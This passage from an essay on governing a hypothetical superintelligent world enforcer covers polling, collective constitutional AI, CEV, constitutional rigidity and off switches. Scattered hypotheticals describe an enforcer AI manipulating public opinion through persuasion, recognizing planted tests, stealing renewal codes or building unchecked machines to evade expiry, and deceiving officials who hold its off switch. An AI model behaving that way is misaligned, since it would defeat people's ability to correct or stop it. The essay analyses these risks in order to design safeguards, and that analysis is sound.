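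The powers that governments approved at the start could also grow considerably. The proposal would initially limit training a system to 10^24 arithmetic operations, and it cites an estimate that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train leading models. It would lower the limit over time, because better methods will let people build equally capable systems with less computation. If the limit halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in a decade. A treaty that at first restricted a few dozen organizations might then restrict thousands, so its founders would need to decide whether each reduction required a new vote.

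By contrast, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes public support an explicit condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Its supporters include Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

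The Statement requires strong public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. If "strong" meant 60%, and 55% of people wanted superintelligence, the ban would stay in place against the wishes of a majority. Its supporters can reply that building superintelligence would expose everyone to danger, so the builders are the ones who need permission. The organizers' press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, similarly objects that companies are proceeding without broad public consent. The reply is persuasive if the danger is real and a ban imposes few burdens, but weaker if the ban needs intrusive enforcement, because the people under surveillance could also object that they had not consented.

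Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organizers' polling, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. But the poll covered only American adults, about 3% of the world's population. It also measured support for a principle, and people who want a ban may not want the inspections or the world authority needed to enforce one. The Statement doesn't specify whose buy-in would count or who would measure it. Under a ban that no country could escape, whoever judged whether there was enough public buy-in would decide when superintelligence could be built.

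## Designs that follow public opinion

A founding vote records what people wanted on one day, perhaps decades ago. Another kind of design would keep measuring what people want and change the enforcer's rules to match. If the public came to think a ban was too strict, the ban would loosen without a new treaty.

A system that follows public opinion collects people's views, combines them into a decision and changes the rules accordingly. It repeats this process after people have lived under the new rules. Its designers must choose whose views to collect, how to combine them, how quickly to change the rules in response and which rules public opinion cannot change.

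Designers must also decide what counts as public opinion. A poll may record only people's first reactions to a question they have never considered, and they may answer differently after discussing it. Yudkowsky proposed following what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This might protect the system from people's ignorance and haste, but nobody could check the result simply by asking them.

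### Collecting and combining views

Researchers have tried out parts of the loop on AI chatbots, because developers already train these on written rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 American adults to help write such rules. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and added their own (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it.

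The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but it left out anyone unfamiliar with AI that generates text or images. That filter makes sense for a chatbot, but for a world enforcer it would exclude people like the girl in Azerbaijan, who has never heard of AI but shares the danger.

The researchers also decided which requests to consider. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. The decision was reasonable, but people running an enforcer could use the same power to dismiss a popular demand for fewer cameras as impractical.

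To combine the votes, software sorted participants by opinion into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which is the share of people who agree in one group multiplied by the share who agree in the other.

Suppose the larger group has two-thirds of the people. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one has 77% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement with 75% support in each group scores 0.56. Group-aware consensus therefore ranks the second statement higher, even though the first would win a simple count.

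The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, which two groups reach if 85% of each supports the statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and dissenters would indeed have to live with the result. But the scoring makes it hard for a large group to impose something that a smaller one strongly opposes. It also becomes stricter with more groups. With five, 85% support in each gives a score of only 0.44, so whoever decides how to sort participants into groups has some control over how much the enforcer may forbid.

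The public's constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with one that Anthropic wrote, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it did as well on language and mathematics tests as the model trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. An enforcer would face such conflicts constantly, since almost everyone wants both safety and privacy.

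Later consultations have been more international. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries. Participants ranked possible replies to difficult prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its chatbots should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, but its internal reviewers decided which ones to adopt. The reviewers considered dangers such as mass manipulation, which participants had little reason to think about when judging one reply at a time. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

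In December 2025 an AI interviewer built by Anthropic questioned 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Everyone interviewed used Anthropic's chatbot Claude, as Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains, so the survey left out people who avoid AI. The sample was about 80 times as large as OpenAI's but did not represent the world's population. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. If an enforcer did the same, it would be interviewing the people meant to judge it and interpreting their answers.

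### How quickly the rules should change

Suppose 51% of people support a ban, and the enforcer polls 1,000 people chosen at random each month. The standard error of each poll is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, but support is only one point above half. About 26% of polls will therefore show support below half.

If the enforcer followed every poll, the rule would switch whenever two consecutive polls disagreed. The chance of this is 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38%. The ban would start or stop four or five times a year even though nobody had changed their mind.

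The designers could prevent most false switches by lifting the ban only when a poll shows less than 45% support. The table compares the two rules.

| True support for the ban | Chance that a poll shows under 50% | Chance that a poll shows under 45% | Average wait before the 45% rule lifts the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26% | Under 0.01% | About 1,100 years |
| 48% | 90% | 3% | About 3 years |
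| 46% | 99% | 26% | About 4 months |
| 44% | Over 99.9% | 74% | Between 1 and 2 months |

The 45% rule almost never lifts a ban that the majority supports, and it responds quickly to a large change of opinion. But if support falls to 48%, the new majority waits about three years on average for the ban to be lifted.

A larger poll would avoid this trade-off. With about 13,500 people in each poll, only 1% of polls would wrongly show a majority against the ban, and the threshold could stay at 50%. But a larger sample doesn't correct for a slanted question. If the wording lowered measured support by two points, to 49%, a poll of 1,000 people would wrongly show a majority against the ban 74% of the time, and a poll of 100,000 would do so almost every time.

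Public opinion can also shift in ways that people later regret. After an attack, a majority might want the enforcer to search every home, and a year later the same people might be ashamed of having wanted that. To guard against this, the designers could require support in two polls, taken several months apart, before the enforcer gains a new power.

Some rules shouldn't follow the polls. If a ban on an easily made weapon lapsed for a month because of a sampling error, somebody could build the weapon in that time. Monthly polls are better suited to details such as how long the enforcer keeps recordings. OpenAI is similarly less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the higher levels of its Model Spec.

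The polling method needs protection too, because otherwise a temporary majority could make itself permanent by removing its opponents from the sample. But every rule that public opinion can't change leaves some power with the people who wrote the original rules.

### Opinion after discussion

Citizens may give more useful answers after hearing the other side than they would in a phone poll, but discussion is slow and usually works only in small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known attempt to speed it up, a test of an AI mediator on 5,734 people. The researchers called the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about democracy as reasoned discussion.

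Members of a small group first wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the winning statements to the group. Members ranked them, criticized the favourite and received revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

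Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups that used the AI mediator became less divided, but groups that discussed the question without one did not. The preference for the AI's statements was modest, but the AI wrote them in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

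*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but that the statements written after the criticisms gave minorities more weight than that. This extra weight might be welcome in a decision about home surveillance, but dangerous if the minority wanted to keep a weapon.

The simulated election uses only rankings, so it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. OpenAI later released data in which people rated features of a reply from −10 to 10. Ratings like these would reveal a minority that cared a great deal, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that people can gain an advantage by exaggerating. For example, anyone who mildly disliked inspections would have a reason to answer −10.

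The second model might also misread people who write in non-standard English or in another language. Their simulated ballots would then be less accurate than everyone else's, and these people might never find out. The first model influences the outcome in a different way, because a position it never drafts can't win.

*Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human side of democratic discussion. This matters for legitimacy because people who argue face to face learn that their opponents are sincere, which may help them accept defeat. They might not learn this from a paragraph written by a machine.

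People may also agree on a statement because it is vague. Almost any group could agree that dangerous research needs strong but proportionate oversight, but the enforcer would still have to decide whether to enter a particular laboratory.

The Global Dialogues programme, which asks a sample of the world's population about AI every other month, is the closest thing to a regular worldwide discussion. Its organizers want considered judgements from people who have faced trade-offs and disagreement. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports more than 6,000 participants in seven rounds, while the same organization's *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 in six dialogues during 2025. Companies and governments can use or ignore the results. If the answers set the rules for a world enforcer, interest groups would have far more reason to coach, bribe or threaten the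 participants.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligent AI to act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of all humanity. He defined this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would predict what each person would want under these conditions and act where the predictions agreed. For example, a voter might oppose banning a device because she wrongly believes it is harmless. The AI would count her as a supporter of the ban if learning the truth would change her mind.

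Yudkowsky names three things that make a volition harder to act on. Spread means the AI cannot predict what a person would want, and muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. Within two days, he revised the proposal so that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace these rules.

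A bias towards prevention seems ideal for an enforcer, whose main job is to forbid things, but it could also block the surveillance the enforcer needs. If a few strong objections are enough to stop something, they might stop both a weapon and the only effective way of finding it.

The most familiar objection to CEV is that people's wishes may not converge. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would correct. Hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. These reasons are fairly convincing when the question is whether to ban a weapon that would kill its user's friends and enemies alike. They are weaker when people disagree about whether to accept a camera at home to reduce a small risk, because both sides may understand the facts perfectly.

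Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent. In that case, he says, the AI must not force an answer but should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely. This is sensible advice for an AI that has no duties yet, but a protective enforcer could shut down safely only if a standby system took over.

The result may also depend on how the programmers define the extrapolation. One person might expect to become wiser through science and another through prayer, and the AI needs an initial definition of growth. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions could lead to different stable results. If the first attempt failed, he would let the programmers try other definitions, but he suggests a limit of about three so that they could not keep searching for an outcome they liked.

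CEV could also be cruel to minorities. Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because this would impose the programmers' values on everyone, and he guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. This would put an enormous burden on one person, who would also have to tell a moral disaster from a future that was merely strange.

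Finally, people have no obvious way to dispute what the AI claims they would want. Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He answers that people extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere in each other's lives, and that a superintelligence would need different precautions. He may be right, but a reliable AI and a mistaken one would both tell Fred this, so it wouldn't help him judge which one he was dealing with.

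Even an accurate extrapolation would not be consent. The business in Simmons's example could not justify its bills by proving that better-informed customers would have ordered its services. Yudkowsky himself says that a CEV has no moral authority, and he expected direct voting to replace it once people were wise enough. His proposal is therefore better understood as a way to choose an AI's first goal than as a source of legitimacy.

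### When the enforcer shapes opinion

If an enforcer's goal is to do what people want, it can achieve this by changing its rules or by changing what people want. The second method may be easier for an AI that is good at persuasion. Every poll would then show public approval, but only because the enforcer had persuaded people to approve.

The best evidence of how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI moved ratings by about 13 points. The 56 elite debaters among the human persuaders, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, even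 though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If 49% of the world supported a ban and 51% opposed it, and the enforcer talked to one opponent in ten just before the poll and persuaded 48% of them, support would rise to about 51.4%.

With 8 billion people, this would take about 400 million conversations. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. At that length, almost 50,000 human canvassers would need a year to hold them all, but an AI could do it within a week. The estimate may be too high, because participants were paid volunteers and some might have changed their minds anyway. The experiments also didn't cover anything as personal as a camera at home.

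AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

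When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. One campaign would not maintain a majority for long, but an enforcer that followed monthly polls would only need each effect to last until the next poll. The 45% rule would make an unpopular ban even easier to preserve, because the enforcer would need to keep support at 45% instead of 50%.

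An enforcer could also influence people without lying. It could publicize every plot it stopped and say little about the innocent people it arrested. It would know who was frightened or wavering if it already monitored their conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention two possible limits on AI's power over opinion. AI may fail to reach the people it is supposed to persuade, and cheap persuasion may help small groups compete with powerful ones. Neither is likely to constrain the enforcer much. An enforcer that monitored everybody could also reach everybody, and if it had banned rival AI systems, its critics would have no comparable means of persuasion. They also warn that power may flow to whoever supplies persuasive AI, since suppliers can decide which positions their systems will argue for. With rivals banned, the only supplier would be the enforcer or whoever ran it.

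### Protecting the polls

Independent polling is the most obvious safeguard. Several organizations that the enforcer neither funds nor appoints could each draw their own sample and publish their questions and anonymous data. This would make it hard to falsify a result or slant a question without being noticed. People would probably also want the pollsters to be separate from the enforcer. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

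But an honest pollster would accurately report even manufactured opinion, so the designers would also have to limit how the enforcer communicates. Labelling its messages as AI-generated is probably not enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels don't make messages less persuasive. Forcing the enforcer to write at human speed and length is more promising, since this removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The enforcer would still need a cap on its number of conversations, because an AI that is only as persuasive as a champion debater can talk to millions of people at once.

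The enforcer could also stay silent about its own powers for ten months before a vote. If its influence faded as it did in the experiments, only about 15% of it would remain, but that could still decide a close vote. Nobody has tested whether the effect of years of repeated conversations fades as quickly. Complete silence would be unwise, because people need to know about new dangers. Independent auditors could check the enforcer's evidence and publish it with the best case against its proposals.

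Pollsters could test whether these limits were working by choosing some towns at random and keeping the enforcer's messages out of them. If they polled 5,000 people in these towns and 5,000 elsewhere, they would usually detect a difference of three percentage points. The comparison would understate the enforcer's influence, because people talk to friends in other towns.

The designers could tell the enforcer to follow the opinions people would have held without its influence, instead of limiting what it says. But it would then have to estimate the views of a hypothetical public, and those estimates would be hard to check, as with CEV. Limits on its messages are easier for outsiders to verify. These limits would have to be among the rules that polls cannot change, or the enforcer could persuade people to remove them.

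## How rigidity and legitimacy limit each other

A system that follows public opinion still needs some fixed rules, such as the limits on its messages. Other fixed rules can disconnect it from the public. An enforcer with a fixed list can carry out a democratic decision exactly, but if voters later change their minds, it can't follow them unless somebody can edit the list. An AI with wide discretion can adapt to new dangers and opinions, but people will find it harder to tell whether it is still doing what they asked.

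The table combines the three kinds of enforcer with the three sources of legitimacy.

| | Accident or force | Democratic decision | Following public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Predictable but unauthorized: people can read the rules, but they never chose them | Faithful but dated: it does what voters approved, even after they change their minds | Workable if the list stays open: the machine applies whatever the latest version contains |
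| Autonomous AI | Hardest to justify: nobody chose it, and few people could follow or correct its decisions | Adaptable but hard to check: voters set the goal, and the AI decides what it requires | Responsive but open to manipulation: it can change its rules or change people's minds |
| Collective agent | Open to reform: officials could accept elections later, though a merged mind might see no need | Easiest to correct: courts and parliaments can overrule it while they remain independent | Quick but excitable: officials who share the public's fears may act on them too fast |

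Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* sorts possible futures by Aristotle's questions of how many rule and for whose benefit. Under this scheme, a singleton run by one AI is a philosopher king if the AI takes human welfare into account, and a tyranny if it doesn't. This classification doesn't show whether people could correct a ruler that began well and later made a mistake.

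### A laboratory method that is on no list

Suppose a laboratory finds a new way to use modified viruses to carry healthy genes into patients, which could save 200,000 lives a year. Somebody could use the same method to make a deadly contagious virus. Experts estimate that unrestricted use would bring a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills a billion people, or 100,000 expected deaths. Licensing only a few secure hospitals to use the method would still save 180,000 lives a year and would reduce the risk to one in a million, or 1,000 expected deaths. Licensing therefore looks much better than either a ban or unrestricted use.

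If voters had approved a sealed list of dangers ten years earlier, the enforcer would do nothing, because the new method matches nothing on the list. It would be following their decision exactly, although most of them might want restrictions if asked. If they had approved a list of permitted activities instead, the enforcer would block the method, and 200,000 people a year would die for lack of it. No one has judged the method itself in either case, and a sealed system offers no way to do so.

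If the list follows public opinion, people can add a rule that allows the method only in licensed hospitals. Suppose the rule needs majorities in two polls six months apart. The chance of a catastrophe between the polls is about 1 in 20,000, which may be a risk worth accepting to avoid a panicked decision. But a worldwide poll about the danger would also tell potential attackers about it, so the risk during those months could be far higher.

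A world republic that voters had approved could avoid the publicity by letting a council of biologists question the laboratory in private. The council could issue licences within weeks, and a court could hear appeals. This is probably the best way to handle the case if the biologists understand the danger, but they might miss it, as the laboratory's own scientists might have.

An AI with a mandate from voters might foresee more. Suppose it bans the method even in secure hospitals, because it predicts that their staff will discover a much simpler version within three years and that the secret will leak. A human panel can overrule the AI, but none of its members can follow the reasoning behind the prediction. If the panel always defers, it provides little oversight. If it overrules every decision it can't follow, people lose the foresight they wanted from an AI.

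### Rost's argument about superintelligent authority

According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, difficulties like the panel's expose an assumption behind most theories of government, which is that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He calls this cognitive comparability. People have never had to defend it because it has always been true.

Rost tests it on an imaginary AI that is far more capable than any human institution. The AI has a limited job, such as monitoring threats to human survival, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so his results don't depend on it being hostile. He then applies six requirements, all of which he treats as necessary.

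| Requirement | What it demands | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The AI's right to rule has a defensible basis | Citizens can't assess its reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | It discloses and justifies its actions, and faces sanctions | Its overseers can't judge its performance | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
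| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | Its superior ability gives it power they can't control | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Its success keeps justifying a wider mandate | Better institutions |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Too much depends on one agent | Better institutions |

Rost calls the failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, because they would persist no matter how people built this kind of AI. He says the other two failures depend on current technological limits.

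The legitimacy problem comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who use that power must therefore be able to justify it with reasons citizens can understand.

Rost distinguishes machines whose workings are kept secret from machines whose workings people can't understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. The program was opaque because its developer treated its workings as a trade secret, so publishing them could have solved the problem. A superintelligence might remain incomprehensible even if people could inspect everything inside it. Rost expects this to be the normal case, because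 the AI would be useful precisely for doing mental work that humans can't.

But people can often check an answer they could not have found. If the AI discovered that the laboratory's method could make a common virus lethal, it might suggest an experiment in a sealed facility that would convince any biologist. Showing that a method was safe would be harder, because nobody could check that every possible misuse would fail. The AI's permissions might therefore be harder to justify publicly than many of its bans. A ban based on a forecast of what hospital staff would discover in three years would also be hard to check.

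The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination. On his view, people are unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. A perfectly benevolent AI would similarly dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. People can restructure a human institution that dominates them or replace its officials. Rost argues that these remedies fail when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

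A simple fixed list does better on both requirements. Citizens can read it, and the machine that applies it has no will of its own to impose on them. The people who wrote the list may still dominate everyone else if they alone can edit it.

### What better institutions could repair

Rost thinks existing kinds of institution might solve the other two structural problems. He describes three ways a limited mandate could grow. Legislatures might give the AI more jobs after seeing it do the first one well, a crisis might lead it to exceed its authority and win approval afterwards, and the boundaries of its job might be vague. He suggests constitutional limits on delegation, emergency procedures agreed in advance, and independent rulings about boundaries.

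Those rulings would have to bind the AI. Under European Union rules, national parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something better left to member states. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a draft law on collective action by workers, enough to require the European Commission to review the draft but not to withdraw it. The Commission did withdraw it, but said it had done so because governments didn't support it.

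Rost suggests having several AIs check each other so that not everything depends on one agent. The world could still be a singleton if the AIs settled their disagreements by an agreed procedure. People would be warned whenever the AIs disagreed, but they might not be able to tell which one was right. They would get no warning if the AIs shared a mistake.

Shared weaknesses are also why Rost thinks accountability could fail so completely. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governors and eventually replace them. Suppose three such checks each miss 10% of serious abuses. If they work independently, all three miss only one abuse in 1,000. But if they all depend on overseers understanding what the institution is doing, an abuse the overseers can't recognize may get past all three, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%.

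Rost considers the objection that a framework drawn from democratic theory was bound to reject a superhuman ruler. He answers that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions and therefore isn't rigged. This is a fair reply, but his result still depends heavily on a definition. He calls a gap in ability radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is unsurprising that those checks fail under a radical gap. It remains unclear whether a useful enforcer would have to be that capable. If a system that tracked chips and laboratory supplies were enough, human experts could probably still judge its work, and much of Rost's argument would not apply.

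### Whether a track record would be enough

People could judge even an incomprehensible AI by its results. Raz's service conception of authority allows for this, and Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI. But he thinks such judgments would be difficult, because the AI would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and because it could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

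Planted tests would avoid the first obstacle. Overseers could secretly stage harmless imitations of plots, along with innocent projects that looked suspicious, and see how the AI classified them. After 3,000 imitation plots without a miss, they could be 95% confident that the AI would miss fewer than one in 1,000 plots of the same kind. They would need about 2.3 million tests without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that the AI met the panopticon example's limit of 1.3 misses per million. A very capable AI might also learn to recognize the tests, and overseers could stage only dangers they already understood.

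People could review old bans on unfamiliar dangers once human scientists understood the banned methods. If they came to understand 200 methods and agreed with 190 of the bans, they would have good reason to take the next ban seriously. However, the methods they understood would probably be the easier cases, and a strict ban might prevent the research needed to tell whether it was justified. Letting independent scientists study banned methods in sealed laboratories would help, but it would carry some risk.

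A record of this kind would partly meet Rost's objection about public reason. Rawls's principle, as Rost presents it, applies to constitutional essentials, so citizens may not need to understand every decision. They could understand and endorse a rule that governments should accept the AI's judgement on laboratory safety while its record remains good. Such a rule is a much less adequate justification when the AI orders an arrest, because the person arrested deserves reasons specific to their case.

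A good record shows how the AI has used its power, but it would not answer the objection about domination, because Pettit's test is whether people can control that power. To meet that test, people would need a way to change the AI's rules or stop it.

### Ulysses and his crew

Founders may want to make such changes difficult. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without sailing to his death. Voters who feared that an attack would make them panic, or that fifty years without one would make them careless, could likewise adopt some rules that they could not later change.

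Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Their case is easy because they know the song will bewitch him. A public that wants to lift the ban on the laboratory's method may have grown careless, or it may have learned to use the method safely. An enforcer with little discretion can't tell these cases apart, and one with wide discretion would be deciding for itself when to obey the public.

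In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) gives up his earlier view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He was influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth, and notes that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears. The founders of an enforcer would mostly bind other people, including opponents who had voted against it and everyone born later.

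Supermajority rules bind a population by giving a minority a veto. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a minority should be able to block constitutional amendments. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, report that two-thirds is the most common threshold for national legislatures. Norway also requires an election between an amendment's proposal and the final vote.

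For an enforcer, requiring an election may be more useful than requiring a supermajority. If a simple majority could pass a change but had to confirm it after an election, the delay would guard against panic, and a lasting majority could still make the change. Waiting could be dangerous when a new weapon appeared, so the founders could allow temporary bans that lapsed unless voters confirmed them.

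An unamendable clause goes further and binds even a unanimous public. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza's example of the Persians, whose kings could not repeal an established law. The rule was supposed to restrain a foolish king. In the biblical story that Spinoza cites, officials who want to destroy Daniel trick King Darius into signing a decree, and the rule then forces him to throw Daniel to the lions although he wants to save him.

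Modern founders have used unamendable clauses for good and bad purposes. Germany's constitution bars amendments to certain provisions, while Fiji's 2013 constitution does the same for provisions that give immunity to people who took part in the country's coups. Tunisia's 2014 constitution also had several unamendable provisions, but President Kais Saied replaced the whole document in 2022.

### How long constitutions last

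Many constitutions are eventually replaced. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 of them, suspended 82 and kept 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. Ginsburg and Melton report that the finished study put the average at 19 years, the same term Jefferson proposed.

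Constitutions that were easy to amend lasted much longer than those that were hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimated ease of amendment from the formal procedure, such as the majority needed and the number of bodies that had to agree. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder.

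They explain that a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids may amend the text if that is easy, but may discard the whole document if amendment is hard. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have kept President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived.

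These cases also show that a constitution can survive by losing an important limit. An enforcer's charter might last for centuries because its operators could remove every restriction on themselves by amendment. A charter that is easy to amend is therefore safer if the public can propose and reject changes without the operators' help.

The comparison doesn't prove that easy amendment makes constitutions last longer, because countries whose factions trust each other may be more willing to adopt easy amendment procedures. Hirschl (2010), in *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*, welcomes the study but notes that it treats social and political conditions less thoroughly than constitutional design. Ginsburg and Melton also warn that flexibility is harder to measure than it looks. A country's political habits may affect how often it amends its constitution as much as its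 formal rules do.

The evidence is even harder to apply to a system with no outside rival. In the study, a coup more than doubled the yearly risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Each new constitution in a neighbouring country raised it by about 12%. A singleton would have no neighbours to imitate or lose a war to, and it could probably stop a coup. A rigid charter might therefore survive even if almost everyone wanted to replace it. People can replace an unamendable national constitution by going outside its rules, but a singleton's subjects might have only the procedures its founders gave them. An amendment procedure would thus matter more than it does in any existing state, and an unamendable mistake would be much worse.

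Written limits would also need people able to defend them. Elkins and colleagues argue that nobody outside a state enforces its constitution, so citizens and officials must do it together. A person who resists alone will probably fail, which gives everyone a reason to wait for others. Clear written limits help because people can agree that a ruler has broken them. But an enforcer that listened to private conversations could stop its critics before they organized, so its charter would have to protect some places where it could not listen.

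### Expiry dates and off switches

Expiry dates put the burden on those who want the system to continue, but somebody must be able to enforce them. Roman dictators received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes such restraint partly to social expectations and to the consequences of staying in office. Neither stopped Julius Caesar from becoming dictator for life four centuries later.

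The builders of an enforcer could make it expire automatically, for example by having each machine stop working unless an elected assembly sent it a new code every year. A machine that only matches triggers has no reason to evade this requirement, but an AI whose goal was to keep protecting people might steal the code or build machines that didn't need one. Automatic expiry is therefore most reliable in an enforcer with little discretion, which is also the kind that most needs regular revision.

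An off switch lets people stop the enforcer before its expiry date. In the earlier example, any one of 20 officials could use it, which made wrongful shutdowns too likely. Requiring several officials to agree would sharply reduce this risk but also make a dangerous enforcer harder to stop. The table again assumes that each official has a 1% chance per year of acting wrongly, independently of the others.

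| Officials who must agree | Yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of stopping a dangerous enforcer if each official has a 50% chance of acting | The same if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 18% | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| 3 of 20 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 32% |
| 5 of 20 | About 1 in 730,000 | 99% | 4% |

Requiring three votes seems sensible if the officials are free to act, but even three may be too many if the enforcer has deceived or frightened most of them. The system would also have to be corrigible, since no voting rule helps if the switch no longer works.

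A working switch held by officials whom the public could replace would partly meet Pettit's requirement, but it would be a poor way to contest a single decision. If the enforcer wrongly banned the laboratory's method, the officials would be very unlikely to turn off the whole system, because that would expose the world to every other danger for the sake of one treatment. An AI could predict this. People would also need smaller powers, such as the power to suspend one ban, release one prisoner or close one monitoring programme while the rest of the system kept running.

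## What happens if the system turns bad, and how long it could last

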